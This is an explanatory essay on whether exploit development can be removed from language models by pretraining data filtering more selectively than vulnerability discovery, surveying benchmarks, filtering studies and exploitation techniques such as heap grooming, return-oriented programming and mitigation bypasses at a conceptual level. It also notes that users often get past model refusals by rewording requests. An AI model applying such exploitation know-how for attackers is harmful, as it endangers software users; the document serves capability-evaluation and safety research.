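# Is exploit development more separable from general coding than vulnerability discovery?

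## Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's machine. Vulnerability discovery is the work of finding such a flaw and recognising it as one. Exploit development, or exploitation, is the work of turning a known flaw into an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to reach an attacker's goal. Breaking into a live network is a separate task.

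An attacker needs both skills, but a defender could mostly manage with discovery, since a developer who knows where a flaw is can usually fix it without writing an exploit. The difference also matters for judging AI models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, assesses the two separately and finds a clear jump in exploitation but an uncertain one in discovery.

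Definitions of an exploit vary within the field. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability "to achieve some effect", which may be only to show that the vulnerability exists. The rest of this discussion needs a narrower definition, which separates an exploit from a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers a flaw, often by crashing the program, without giving an attacker control. Epoch AI, however, counts a precisely engineered crash as exploit development. A claim that a model "can exploit" a flaw may therefore mean that it crashed a program or that it achieved something very different, taking control of the program.

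### How data can change what a program does

A running program keeps its instructions and data in the same memory, a long row of cells numbered by address. Many cells hold the addresses of other cells, called pointers, which the program uses to find a picture, say, or its next instructions. C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, don't automatically stop a program from writing past the end of the space it has set aside for an item. The extra data overwrites the cells that follow. If those cells held an address and the extra data is, say, text from a file, the program will use that text as the address.

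Memory corruption accounts for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in the Google, Microsoft and Mozilla reports cited in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a set of teaching notes from Portland State University, traces it partly to instructions and data sharing the same memory, with no hardware tag to separate instructions from bytes that a user typed. Current machines can mark whole regions of memory as data that the processor must not execute, so this explanation is slightly too simple for them. Attackers get round this protection by reusing instructions that the program already contains.

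*SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, describes a sequence common to memory-corruption attacks. First, a pointer becomes invalid because it runs past the end of its object or because the program has already freed the object. Then the program uses that pointer to read or write. A read can leak data or load a false value. A write can corrupt data, including another pointer, which starts the sequence again with an error that may be more useful to the attacker. The attacker does not have to alter the program's instructions. In one of the survey's examples, an overflow changes the variable that records whether a user is an administrator, and the program's unmodified code then grants the user administrator privileges.

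### A toy flaw, from suspicion to control

Suppose a small program imports contact lists. Each record in a file begins with the length of the contact's name, followed by the name itself. For every contact, the program reserves 32 cells of memory for the name. Directly after them it stores the address of the contact's photo, and then the address of the routine that displays the contact. On import, the program copies as many characters as the record's length field specifies, without checking that length against 32. Flaws of this type are common enough to have an entry, *CWE-130*, in MITRE's standard public catalogue of software weaknesses.

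Someone reading the code notices that it copies a record without first checking the record's length. At this point they only suspect a vulnerability, because another part of the program may reject long records before they reach the copy. If it does, the missing check is not a vulnerability.

**Reaching.** The next step is to build a file that passes the program's earlier checks, such as those for the header and version number, so that the flawed line copies data using a length chosen by the file's author. Reaching that line doesn't cause an error if the length is safe, such as 20.

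**Crashing.** With a length of 5,000, the copy overwrites many neighbouring cells. The program tries to use the overwritten contents as addresses, and the operating system shuts it down. The file is now a PoC, and discovery is complete because the crash shows that the flaw is real and an outsider can reach it. Crashing a server that many people rely on may be harm enough, but the attacker has not controlled anything beyond making the program stop. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line, saying that a PoC proves that outside input can trigger the flaw but doesn't establish whether anyone could do damage with it.

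**Gaining a primitive.** A name that is only slightly too long is more useful to the attacker than a much longer one, because it replaces the photo's address and leaves everything else in order. When the program tries to fetch the photo, it fetches whatever is at the address given in the file. The attacker can now read memory at a chosen address. A reusable ability like this, gained from a flaw, is called a primitive. To get this far, the attacker had to learn what sits next to the name in memory, which the flawed line of code does not show. They still cannot change what the program does. They also may not know which addresses are worth reading, since modern systems shuffle them each time a program starts, and getting past that can take another trick or a second flaw.

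**Gaining control.** A slightly longer name also replaces the address of the display routine. When someone opens the contact, the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose. If the attacker has arranged for useful instructions to be there, they have arbitrary code execution (ACE), meaning the target runs instructions of their choice. Even then, the exploit may work on one version of the program and fail on the next, or succeed only one time in five. Cheng and colleagues note that stability is often critical in practice because an attacker may get only one attempt.

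Not every exploit needs this many steps. MITRE lists the Heartbleed bug under the same entry as the toy flaw. In Heartbleed, an inconsistent length made the program send back memory beyond the end of a message, which could include private cryptographic keys. An attacker who wanted the keys could get them from that read alone.

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 paper by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, formalizes the boundary between the two tasks. It starts from the machine the programmer had in mind, which has a fixed set of states and permitted moves between them. The real program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer. A vulnerability is a way of pushing the computer into a "weird state", one with no counterpart in the design. The program may then keep applying its ordinary operations to contents that no longer make sense, with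 each further input from the attacker selecting the next operation. The inputs now act as instructions for an accidental computer, the "weird machine". Exploitation means choosing a good state to start from, entering the weird state, and programming the weird machine until it breaks one of the security rules. In the toy case, the overlong record enters the weird state, a crash means that the weird machine halted at once, and an exploit is a program for it that does something the attacker wants.

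This definition seems better than tying exploitation to ACE, because it also covers the administrator variable and the stolen keys. It also explains why writing an exploit can be a much larger task than finding the flaw. A single way into a weird state probably allows infinitely many different exploits, according to Dullien, and the attacker has to work out the accidental computer's instructions while writing for it.

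### Where the boundary blurs

For many website flaws, finding the flaw and writing the exploit are almost the same task. A site may build a database query or a system command by pasting a visitor's text into a template. If it doesn't keep that text separate from the command, a visitor can type something that runs as part of it. Whoever spots the missing separation more or less knows what to type. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that exploiting simple flaws of this kind often takes just a few lines. The attacker doesn't have to guide the program through a precise series of states, and programs in the languages involved usually keep running after a failed attempt, so the attacker can try again. It is hard to see how any intervention could remove a model's ability to exploit these flaws without also removing its ability to find them. If the two tasks are separable,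 it is for memory corruption and other flaws where it takes a lot of work to get from triggering the flaw to controlling the program.

Reproducing a crash from a description is harder to classify. This is the main task in CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues that draws 1,507 cases from past flaws in 188 software projects. An AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) receives a written description of a flaw and the source code from before the repair. It has to produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The task isn't discovery, because someone else has already found the flaw, and it isn't exploitation, because the agent doesn't have to gain control of the program. It covers only reaching the flaw and triggering the crash. This still takes real work. CyberGym cites a survey in which human experts needed about five hours to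 reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. If the agent gets no description, the same set-up becomes a discovery task.

Scores on CyberGym have risen quickly. In the original 2025 experiments, the best were roughly 20%. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined a full run by the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which scored 85.3%. Some of the successes were crashes from the wrong flaw. In one task, the intended flaw was in how HarfBuzz, a text layout library, parses one type of font table. The model's input instead triggered an unchecked index in a different parser, and it passed because the repaired version happened to fix that as well. The agent had, in effect, done some discovery by accident. When Ding and Wu counted only crashes from the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8%.

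Crash reproduction seems closer to discovery than to exploitation. Like discovery, it requires understanding a codebase well enough to craft an input that reaches the flawed line. Yet Epoch AI includes CyberGym in an index of benchmarks that it describes as mostly measuring how well AI can construct exploits. A high CyberGym score is good evidence that a model can reach and trigger flaws, but almost no evidence that it can build exploit primitives or take control of the program.

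To recognise a flaw as a vulnerability and decide how urgently it needs repair, someone has to ask what an attacker could do with it, which is a question about exploitation. Dullien recalls that much of the profession wrongly believed attackers could make no serious use of certain flaws in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server, or of random memory errors caused by faulty hardware.

Whether a flaw can be exploited can depend on details unrelated to the flaw itself. Dullien wrote the same small password-keeping program twice, once with its records in a plain array and once in linked lists, where each record holds the address of the next. He then imagined an attacker who can flip any single bit of the stored data at any moment. This attacker can extract another user's secret from the linked-list version, but Dullien proved that the bit flip gives no meaningful advantage over guessing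 against the array version.

Many flaws probably cannot lead to full control. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn each of 898 real vulnerabilities into working code execution. Wang, Schiller and colleagues told Epoch AI that they expect only 60–70% of these flaws to permit this, even with the standard defences switched off.

Defenders can use exploitation to check whether a suspected flaw is real and how serious it is. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview reported fewer false alarms than earlier models partly because it could write exploits. Anthropic grades the crashes its models find in open-source software on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program executes next. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google's reward programme for Android is moving away from flaws in parts of the Linux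 kernel (the core of the operating system) that Google does not maintain, unless the finder has "concrete proof of exploitability". Removing all of a model's exploitation skill would therefore make it less useful for discovery too. It is hard to say how much less, because roughly judging a flaw's severity takes far less skill than writing a finished exploit.

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are most separate in hardened browsers and kernels. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, keeps web pages' objects in a walled-off region of memory. An attacker who can read and write freely inside that region still has to escape from it before they control the engine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which grades how far models get with V8 flaws, reports that Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in its set. The bounty covers N-days, flaws already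 disclosed or patched but still present on machines without the update, so Google is paying for the exploit rather than the discovery.

Most of what an exploit writer has to know is not in the flawed code. The ExploitGym paper by Wang and colleagues contrasts earlier benchmarks, which mainly require reasoning about source code, with exploitation, which requires precise reasoning about the running program's memory layout, processor registers and active defences. CSET similarly notes that defences constrain the attacker at runtime but do not appear in the vulnerable code. This is probably the best reason to suspect that exploitation could be a separate skill, but it is not conclusive, because people who debug operating systems or write compilers also need to know a good deal about running programs.

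### How a model acquires such skills, and what filtering is

A large language model gets its abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. That text includes program code, manuals, bug reports and offensive literature, meaning texts written mainly to explain how people exploit flaws, such as technique papers and write-ups of particular exploits. CSET states that exploitation strategies are widely available online and end up in pretraining data.

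Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a check scores each result, and training makes whatever led to good scores more likely. Programming suits this method well because a computer can run the code against tests. Exploitation also suits it because a machine can check most of the result. ExploitGym hides a secret value that an agent can reach only through unauthorised code execution, and a second model then judges whether the agent used the intended flaw. ExploitGym is built for testing models, but a developer could train a model on tasks built the same way.

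Filtering acts on the first stage. Developers remove chosen documents or passages from the data before they pretrain the model, hoping that it never develops the ability to carry out harmful requests. Training a model to refuse such requests, by contrast, leaves the ability in place.

The proposal to filter out the offensive literature depends on whether exploitation is easier than discovery to remove from a model without harming its ability to code. Discovery looks hard to remove, because finding a missing length check is close to what any careful programmer does when reviewing code. Exploitation looks easier to remove if it depends on tricks that people mostly learn from specialised texts, but much harder if a model that programs well enough can work out the tricks itself. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview points towards the second possibility. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI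 model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the company's researchers said they had not explicitly trained the model to exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. But the model may still have read a great deal about exploitation during training.

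## What it would mean for exploitation to be separable

An ability is separable from coding if a specified intervention can remove it from a model with little loss of coding ability. Saying that exploitation is separable involves three claims, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

The most modest claim is that people or software can tell offensive security literature from ordinary writing about code. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to mark medical passages in pretraining data. It scored 0.894 out of 1 on a measure that falls when the classifier misses medical text or flags other text. Context matters because a word like "virus" can be about virology or computer security. This ambiguity is probably a bigger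 problem for exploitation than for medicine, because words like "overflow" appear in both exploit write-ups and ordinary bug reports.

Even a perfect classifier could leave in text that helps a model learn to write exploits. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge, whereas the text worth removing is whatever makes a model better at medicine. Similarly, a compiler manual that explains how programs arrange their memory is coding text by any reasonable label, but it would still help someone write an exploit. Small amounts of leftover text can also matter. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

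A stronger claim is that removing the text makes a model much worse at exploitation but hardly any worse at coding. The comparison between exploitation and discovery depends on this selective loss.

The strongest claim is that the loss of exploit skill persists when someone tries to reverse it. They might fine-tune the model (train it further, on the missing subject), give it documents that explain the missing techniques, or let it experiment. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from pretraining data, then tested the first two methods. The filtered models largely withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they answered questions about the removed subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The questions were multiple-choice, so they couldn't measure whether a model can recover missing knowledge by experimenting.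 An agent writing an exploit has that option, because it can run an attempt in a debugger, see where it failed and adjust.

How much tampering the loss has to survive depends on who holds the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose internal numbers the developer has published, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers controls the fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company might even welcome a model that can use documents, because it could then provide the removed material only to trusted users.

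### Measuring selective loss

Comparing exploitation with discovery requires a number for selective loss. One candidate starts from the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, and takes their natural logarithm. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 73% has log-odds of about 1. The selectivity ratio is then:

selectivity ratio = (log-odds lost at the target task) ÷ (log-odds lost at coding)

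Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter that removes exploit write-ups cuts a model's success rate from 73% to 27% on exploitation and from 50% to 45% on coding. The losses in log-odds are 2.0 and 0.2, so the ratio is 10. Suppose another filter, which removes material that teaches vulnerability discovery, cuts the success rate from 73% to 50% on discovery and from 50% to 38% on coding. Those losses are about 1.0 and 0.5, so the ratio is 2. Exploitation would then be more separable from coding than discovery is.

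The comparison needs a separate filter for each task. If one filter were used for both, the coding loss would be the same each time, and the ratios would only show which task that filter hurt more. A filter aimed at exploit write-ups would probably hurt exploitation more, even if a better-aimed one could remove discovery with as little coding loss.

The ratio is unreliable when the coding loss is close to zero, because dividing by a small, uncertain number can give almost any result. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) uses a score that subtracts the damage to retained abilities instead of dividing by it. But subtraction gives the same score to a filter that takes 2 units from exploitation and 1 from coding as to a filter that takes 1 and 0. It is probably better to fix the coding loss that a developer would accept, and then compare how much exploitation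 and discovery can each be reduced at that level of coding loss. Rathi and Radford did something close to this. They filtered between 3% and 50% of the pretraining text and compared methods by how bad the models became at medicine for a given amount of damage to biology.

The choice of coding test matters as much as the arithmetic. *DUSK* (2025), which evaluates methods for deleting knowledge from trained models, found that broad test scores fell only slightly, while scores on knowledge closely related to the deleted material fell much more. A coding test limited to building web pages and solving short puzzles could miss the same kind of damage. Low-level coding, such as debugging memory errors and writing device drivers, is probably most at risk from a filter on exploit write-ups, so the test should include plenty of it.

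### How one ability can produce a lag

AI models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them, and it is tempting to take that lag as the sign of a separate skill. A simple illustration shows why it isn't. Nobody has fitted the numbers to data. Give each model a single general ability, t, and each task a difficulty, b, and let the chance of success be:

1 / (1 + exp(−(t − b)))

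The log-odds of success are then just t − b. Set b = 0 for discovery and b = 4 for exploitation.

| General ability t | Discovery | Exploitation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 68 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 26 |
| 8 | over 99% | 98% | 2 |

A model at t = 1 finds most flaws and exploits almost none. At t = 5 it does both well. The gap widens and then closes, even though the formula contains no separate exploitation skill. The lag in time isn't evidence of a separate skill either, because it depends on how fast ability grows. Exploitation reaches 73% four units of ability later than discovery does, which takes two years if ability grows by two units a year and one year if it grows by four.

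The step from t = 1 to t = 5 looks a lot like Epoch AI's finding on Claude Mythos Preview, a clear jump in exploitation and an uncertain one in discovery. A new specialised skill would produce that pattern, but so would a single ability that rose through the steep part of the exploitation curve after the discovery curve had flattened.

The assumption of a single ability has some empirical support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar formula, with an extra slope for each benchmark, to scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and attributed 75% of the variation to one factor.

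These figures are weaker evidence against separability than they look. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* argues that benchmark scores would look nearly the same whether a single deep ability governed every task or developers worked on many unrelated abilities at once because customers wanted them all. The essay finds slight evidence for the second explanation in Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at agentic tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

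*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) illustrates this problem with car journeys. Distance and travel time are different things, but they correlate strongly when everyone drives at about the same speed. A traffic jam weakens that correlation. Nearly all the models in these datasets were presumably trained on the offensive literature, so we can't tell from their scores what would happen to a model trained without it. Filtering that literature out of the training data would be like the traffic jam, because it would change a condition that the models now share.

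The same arithmetic can make general damage look selective. Suppose a filter makes a model less capable overall, lowering t from 5 to 4. Discovery falls from 99% to 98%, while exploitation falls from 73% to 50%. In percentage points, the filter seems to have harmed exploitation about twenty times as much. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall the same problem in schizophrenia research, where many supposedly specific deficits turned out to be artefacts. The patients did worse at almost everything, and a general deficit shows up most on reliable tests of middling difficulty.

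Log-odds avoid this problem in the illustration, since discovery and exploitation each lose 1. But on real benchmarks, the same loss of general ability can lower log-odds by different amounts. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so its log-odds fall further. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of a change in ability depends on assuming this curve, and other curves can fit the scores just as well.

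One remedy is to measure a filter's effect by how much weaker an unfiltered model would have to be to do equally badly. Rathi and Radford measure this in computing power. They estimate that, in medicine, their strongest filter reduced the largest model to the level of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The selectivity ratio would depend less on the choice of benchmark if it were calculated from these reductions instead of raw log-odds.

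### Adding specialised knowledge

We can add a second quantity, s, for what a model has learned from the offensive literature. If s is 2 for a model that has read it and 0 for one that hasn't, and the log-odds of exploitation are t + s − 6, then a model that has read the literature gets t − 4, as before. If all the models have read it, every number in the table stays the same, so we couldn't detect s from the lag alone.

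In this version general ability can make up for missing knowledge because the two add together, but that may not be true in practice. Another version multiplies the chance of managing the general part of the work, given by the old formula with b = 4, by the chance of having the necessary specialised knowledge. Suppose the chance of having that knowledge is close to 100% for a model that has read the literature and 5% for a filtered model, which hasn't. The filtered model's chance of success then couldn't exceed 5%, however much general ability it had.

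| General ability t | Exploitation, unfiltered | Filtered, one ability only | Filtered, knowledge adds | Filtered, knowledge multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% | under 1% |
| 5 | 73% | 73% | 27% | 4% |
| 8 | 98% | 98% | 88% | 5% |
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 5% |

If knowledge adds, a filtered model at t = 7 exploits as well as an unfiltered one at t = 5, so filtering delays progress in exploitation by two units. The selectivity ratio would not show that this protection is temporary. The filter lowers the log-odds of exploitation by 2 at every level of ability, so the ratio can stay just as high while the filtered model goes from failing most of the time to succeeding 98% of the time. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report the filtered model's success rate.

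In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether abilities add or multiply in determining how well eleven fairly small open models solve 1,040 planning puzzles. Two abilities that multiply explained the results best, while two that add explained them little better than one. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to work out what an action would do, but hardly improved the ability to work out which goals were reachable. The improvement in prediction was modest, from 84.7% of held-out results to 86.1%, and planning puzzles are very different from exploits. Still, the result is an example of general progress leaving a bottleneck in place.

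### Observations that would tell the models apart

One test is to compare two models that are equally good at coding and discovery. If a single ability underlies coding, discovery and exploitation, the two models must also be equally good at exploitation. Exam designers use a similar check, differential item functioning, to find questions that are harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied it to language models and found that, on average, 48% of the items it tested in a mathematics benchmark differed significantly in difficulty between English and another language. The same check could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

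The tests used to match models have to be hard enough to show a difference between them. In the one-ability illustration, models at t = 5 and t = 8 both find over 99% of flaws, but the first exploits 73% and the second 98%. Someone who matched them on discovery would wrongly conclude that exploitation is a separate skill. This is a practical problem. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that the best models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

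Better evidence would be a reversal, in which model A is clearly ahead of model B at coding and discovery but clearly behind at exploitation. As long as more ability never lowers a score, no single ability could produce that pattern, whatever the shape of the curves relating ability to scores. Titz recommends state-trace analysis, which looks for such reversals. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove the corresponding result for research on visual awareness. A change that affects one task but not another is much weaker evidence. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that such a pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one underlying ability.

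Even a reversal wouldn't show where the extra ability came from. Model B may have had deliberate cyber training or better tools, or model A may have refused half the tasks. Measuring what the offensive literature contributes requires training two models from scratch in the same way, on data that differ only in whether they include it. If specialised knowledge matters, exploitation should fall further without that literature than general damage to the model would explain, whereas if there is only one ability, it should not. Both models also need the same amount of training text, which O'Brien and colleagues arranged by repeating a little of the remaining data when they trained their filtered models. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would help to show whether knowledge adds to general ability or multiplies it, because larger filtered models would catch up only if it adds.

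Even if filtering failed this test, another intervention might pass it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers chosen knowledge into designated parts of a model. In experiments on a two-language dataset and on Wikipedia's biology articles, the trade-off between what the model lost and what it kept was better with this method than with filtering.

### Refusal, knowledge and practice

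A model that refuses every request for an exploit would get a very high selectivity ratio, since it would score zero at exploitation and lose nothing at coding, but it would still have the skill. Blocking, in which a separate program screens requests and replies, also leaves the model's skill intact. Users can often get past both refusal and blocking by rewording their requests.

Models also vary in how readily they refuse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that strictness of refusal was a separate dimension. Comparisons of exploitation scores have to exclude refusals first, or a model that declines tasks will appear unable to do them.

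Specialised knowledge is also different from practised skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. Exploitation seems to involve both facts and practised skill, which they didn't test. A filter could plausibly remove the fact that a certain memory allocator tends to reuse the block it freed most recently. But exploitation also involves keeping track of dozens of changes to memory while working back from a crash, a skill that a model can practise on ordinary debugging. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) says that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it is a problem that needs finer-grained analysis.

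A developer could also unintentionally undo its own data filtering before the model is finished. A model that has never read an exploit write-up may still go through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, some of which reward working out why a program crashed. Those tasks might be enough to rebuild the missing skill.

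## What the main exploitation techniques require one to know

Some of what exploit writers know comes mainly from the offensive literature. Much of the rest is ordinary systems programming, and a good deal is unwritten. Heap grooming, return-oriented programming and mitigation bypasses all draw on this mixture of knowledge. Attackers developed each technique to get around a particular obstacle, and defenders then made it harder to use.

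### Heap grooming

In the toy contacts program, the photo's address sat directly after the name, so the attacker only had to write a little past the end of the name. Real programs often take memory from a pool called the heap. An allocator, usually library code, hands out blocks of the heap and takes them back when the program frees them. An overflow that starts in one block overwrites whatever is in the next, which may be useless to the attacker. *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (Heelan, Melham and Kroening, 2018) points out that the C standard leaves the order and spacing of blocks unspecified, and that programs give outsiders no direct way to choose them.

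In heap grooming, an attacker arranges blocks of memory indirectly, through the program's normal features. Importing a contact makes the program allocate some blocks, and deleting a contact frees them. Freed blocks leave holes, which the allocator may fill with later requests of a suitable size. By importing and deleting contacts in the right order, an attacker can leave a hole just before a useful object, such as a record that holds the address of a routine. The overlong name then lands in that hole. Use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using an object after freeing it, need similar grooming, but the new object has to land exactly where the old one was. The main difficulty is that each import also allocates blocks the attacker has no use for, and any of them may fill the hole first.

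In 2018, according to Heelan and colleagues, experts mostly solved such puzzles by hand, reading the allocator's source code and then inspecting its state in a running program. The team's system, SHRIKE, instead used random search on the interpreter for the programming language PHP. It cut the tests that come with PHP into fragments, varied them, and recorded which blocks each fragment allocated or freed. Then it strung fragments together at random until two chosen blocks ended up side by side. The team paired three real flaws with ten target objects to make 30 layout problems. SHRIKE solved 21 of them, in under ten minutes on average, including all 15 without noise but only 6 of the 15 with noise.

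SHRIKE's search used no model of the internals of PHP's allocator, so an attacker who can try hundreds of thousands of arrangements may not need one either. But people supplied the flaw, the way to trigger it and the insight that the problem was heap layout. The conditions were also favourable, because the allocator made no random choices and the researchers knew the heap's starting state. Attackers who can already run programs on the machine often have those conditions, but remote attackers usually don't know the starting state. In the team's artificial tests, the noisiest setting cut the success rate on one allocator from 99% to 33%.

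Other heap techniques attack the allocator's own records, such as the sizes of blocks and the addresses of free ones, which many allocators store beside the program's data. Corrupting these records can make the allocator hand out memory at an address the attacker chose. Since many programs share an allocator, the attacker can use such a technique without understanding much about the program. *Automatic Techniques to Systematically Discover New Heap Exploitation Primitives* (Yun, Kapil and Kim, 2019) lists thirteen publications from 2001 to 2016 that introduced 28 heap techniques.

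Yun and colleagues also built a tool, ArcHeap, that rediscovered part of this literature from general principles. They gave it a description of three design features that modern allocators tend to share, a list of ways programs misuse the heap, and a test for results an attacker could use. ArcHeap then tried random sequences of actions. On Linux's default allocator, it found all eight known techniques in the team's comparison, plus five new ones. It also found primitives in eight of the nine allocators the team took from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for automated systems. So one can find many of the named techniques without having read about them. But ArcHeap needed a definition of a useful result, which its designers presumably took from earlier exploits.

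Defenders have responded to grooming mainly by dividing up the heap. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (Erlingsson, 2025) describes allocators that keep blocks of different types, or from different places in the code, in separate regions. Chrome and Apple's operating systems both ship with some form of this. If the division is fine enough, an overflowing name has only other names next to it. The attacker then has to find a valuable object in the same region, and there is no general method for identifying one in a given program. Even grouping blocks by size helps defenders. In tests without noise, Heelan and colleagues' search solved 72% of problems on an allocator that does this and at least 99% on two that don't.

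Newer hardware also checks individual memory accesses. Memory tagging gives a block of memory and the pointers to it matching tags, and the processor stops the program if it uses a pointer with the wrong tag. Schneier on Security's *Apple's New Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes a protection introduced with the iPhone 17 that targets the memory flaws spyware such as Pegasus tends to use. In a demonstration for developers, Apple's tagging interrupted an attempt to exploit a use-after-free flaw. If the first stray access stops the program, grooming the heap achieves little, so the attacker also needs a way to avoid or match the tags.

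### Return-oriented programming

Grooming may let the attacker choose where the processor jumps next, but there have to be useful instructions at the destination. Early exploits hid these instructions in the program's input. Operating systems and processor makers blocked this by preventing any region of memory from being both writable and executable. Szekeres and colleagues note that browsers are a partial exception because they generate machine code while they run.

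Attackers turned to code already in memory. When a program calls a function, it typically stores the return address on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's local variables. An attacker who can overwrite the stack can replace that address with the address of an existing function, and can chain several functions together. Defenders thought this attack was weaker than injecting code because it seemed to allow only a fixed sequence of calls with no branching, and because the maintainers of shared libraries could remove the most dangerous functions.

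*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that neither limit held. Return-oriented programming uses fragments of existing code rather than whole functions. The fragments are often just two or three instructions long, and each ends with a return instruction that jumps to the next address on the stack. Because the attacker controls the stack, they can chain these fragments to carry out any computation.

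Code for Intel's x86 processors contains so many usable fragments because its instructions vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts in the middle of one reads different instructions. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, where someone who starts reading in the wrong place finds unintended words, such as "dress" in "address" or "head" in "the address". Shacham's search program found thousands of usable sequences in one version of the standard C library, which led him to conjecture that any sufficiently large body of x86 code contains enough of them for an attacker to compute anything. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on SPARC processors, whose instructions all have the same length, so it doesn't depend on features specific to x86.

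Roemer and colleagues' history of the technique helps in judging how specialised the idea was. A researcher known as Solar Designer was reusing existing code by 1997. By 2001, others had chained several functions together and mixed in short fragments, and in 2005 Sebastian Krahmer used short fragments alone. Intel and AMD still added support for non-executable memory to their processors, and Roemer and colleagues suggest that defenders may have underestimated what code reuse could do. Specialists took ten years to reach Shacham's result, even though processor manuals and calling conventions (the rules for how functions pass values and return) contained nearly every fact it relies on.

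Once known, however, the idea can be explained in a paragraph. The remaining work is to find code fragments and fit them together. By 2011 several groups had partly automated this work, and at least one commercial debugging tool supported the technique. Most attackers don't need the full power of Shacham's result. On many systems a short chain of fragments can make some memory executable, and the attacker can then run injected code as before.

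Some early defences looked for the technique's unusual use of return instructions. Checkoway, Davi and colleagues evaded them in *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns* by using fragments ending in other instructions that behave like a return. Control-flow integrity (CFI) is a stronger defence because it restricts where jumps can land. Before the program calls a function through a pointer, CFI checks that the pointer leads to the start of a function of a compatible type. Together with protection for return addresses, this stops the attacker from jumping into the middle of a function. Erlingsson lists Windows 10, Android and Chrome among the products that enforce some form of CFI. Apple's devices also check that the program uses each pointer as the right type.

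CFI makes a library's code fragments much less useful to an attacker, who then has to find whole functions that the check allows and that do something helpful in the particular program. How much CFI prevents depends on the flaw. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025) matches types of memory corruption to the checks available in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. CFI blocked exploit paths in two of the paper's four test cases.

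### Getting past the other mitigations

Stack canaries, address randomisation and browser sandboxes each require a different kind of bypass. A canary is a secret value that the compiler places between a function's local variables and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, and the program stops when it checks the value before returning. Attackers usually avoid overwriting the canary. As Szekeres and colleagues note, an error in an array index may let them write directly to the return address. They can also corrupt a different pointer. The survey lists six exploits for flaws from 2011 and 2012 in which attackers took control through function pointers or tables of them, so canaries made no difference. *CleanStack* (2025) adds that existing stack defences miss attacks that change local variables but not the return address.

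Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is the address shuffling from the toy example. All six exploits defeated it with an information leak, which makes the program reveal one of its own addresses. One common way was to overwrite the recorded length of a piece of text, so that reading the text also returned the memory beyond it. Roemer and colleagues explain that ASLR, as commonly deployed, moves each library as one block. A single address can therefore be enough for anyone with a copy of the library to work out where the rest of it is.

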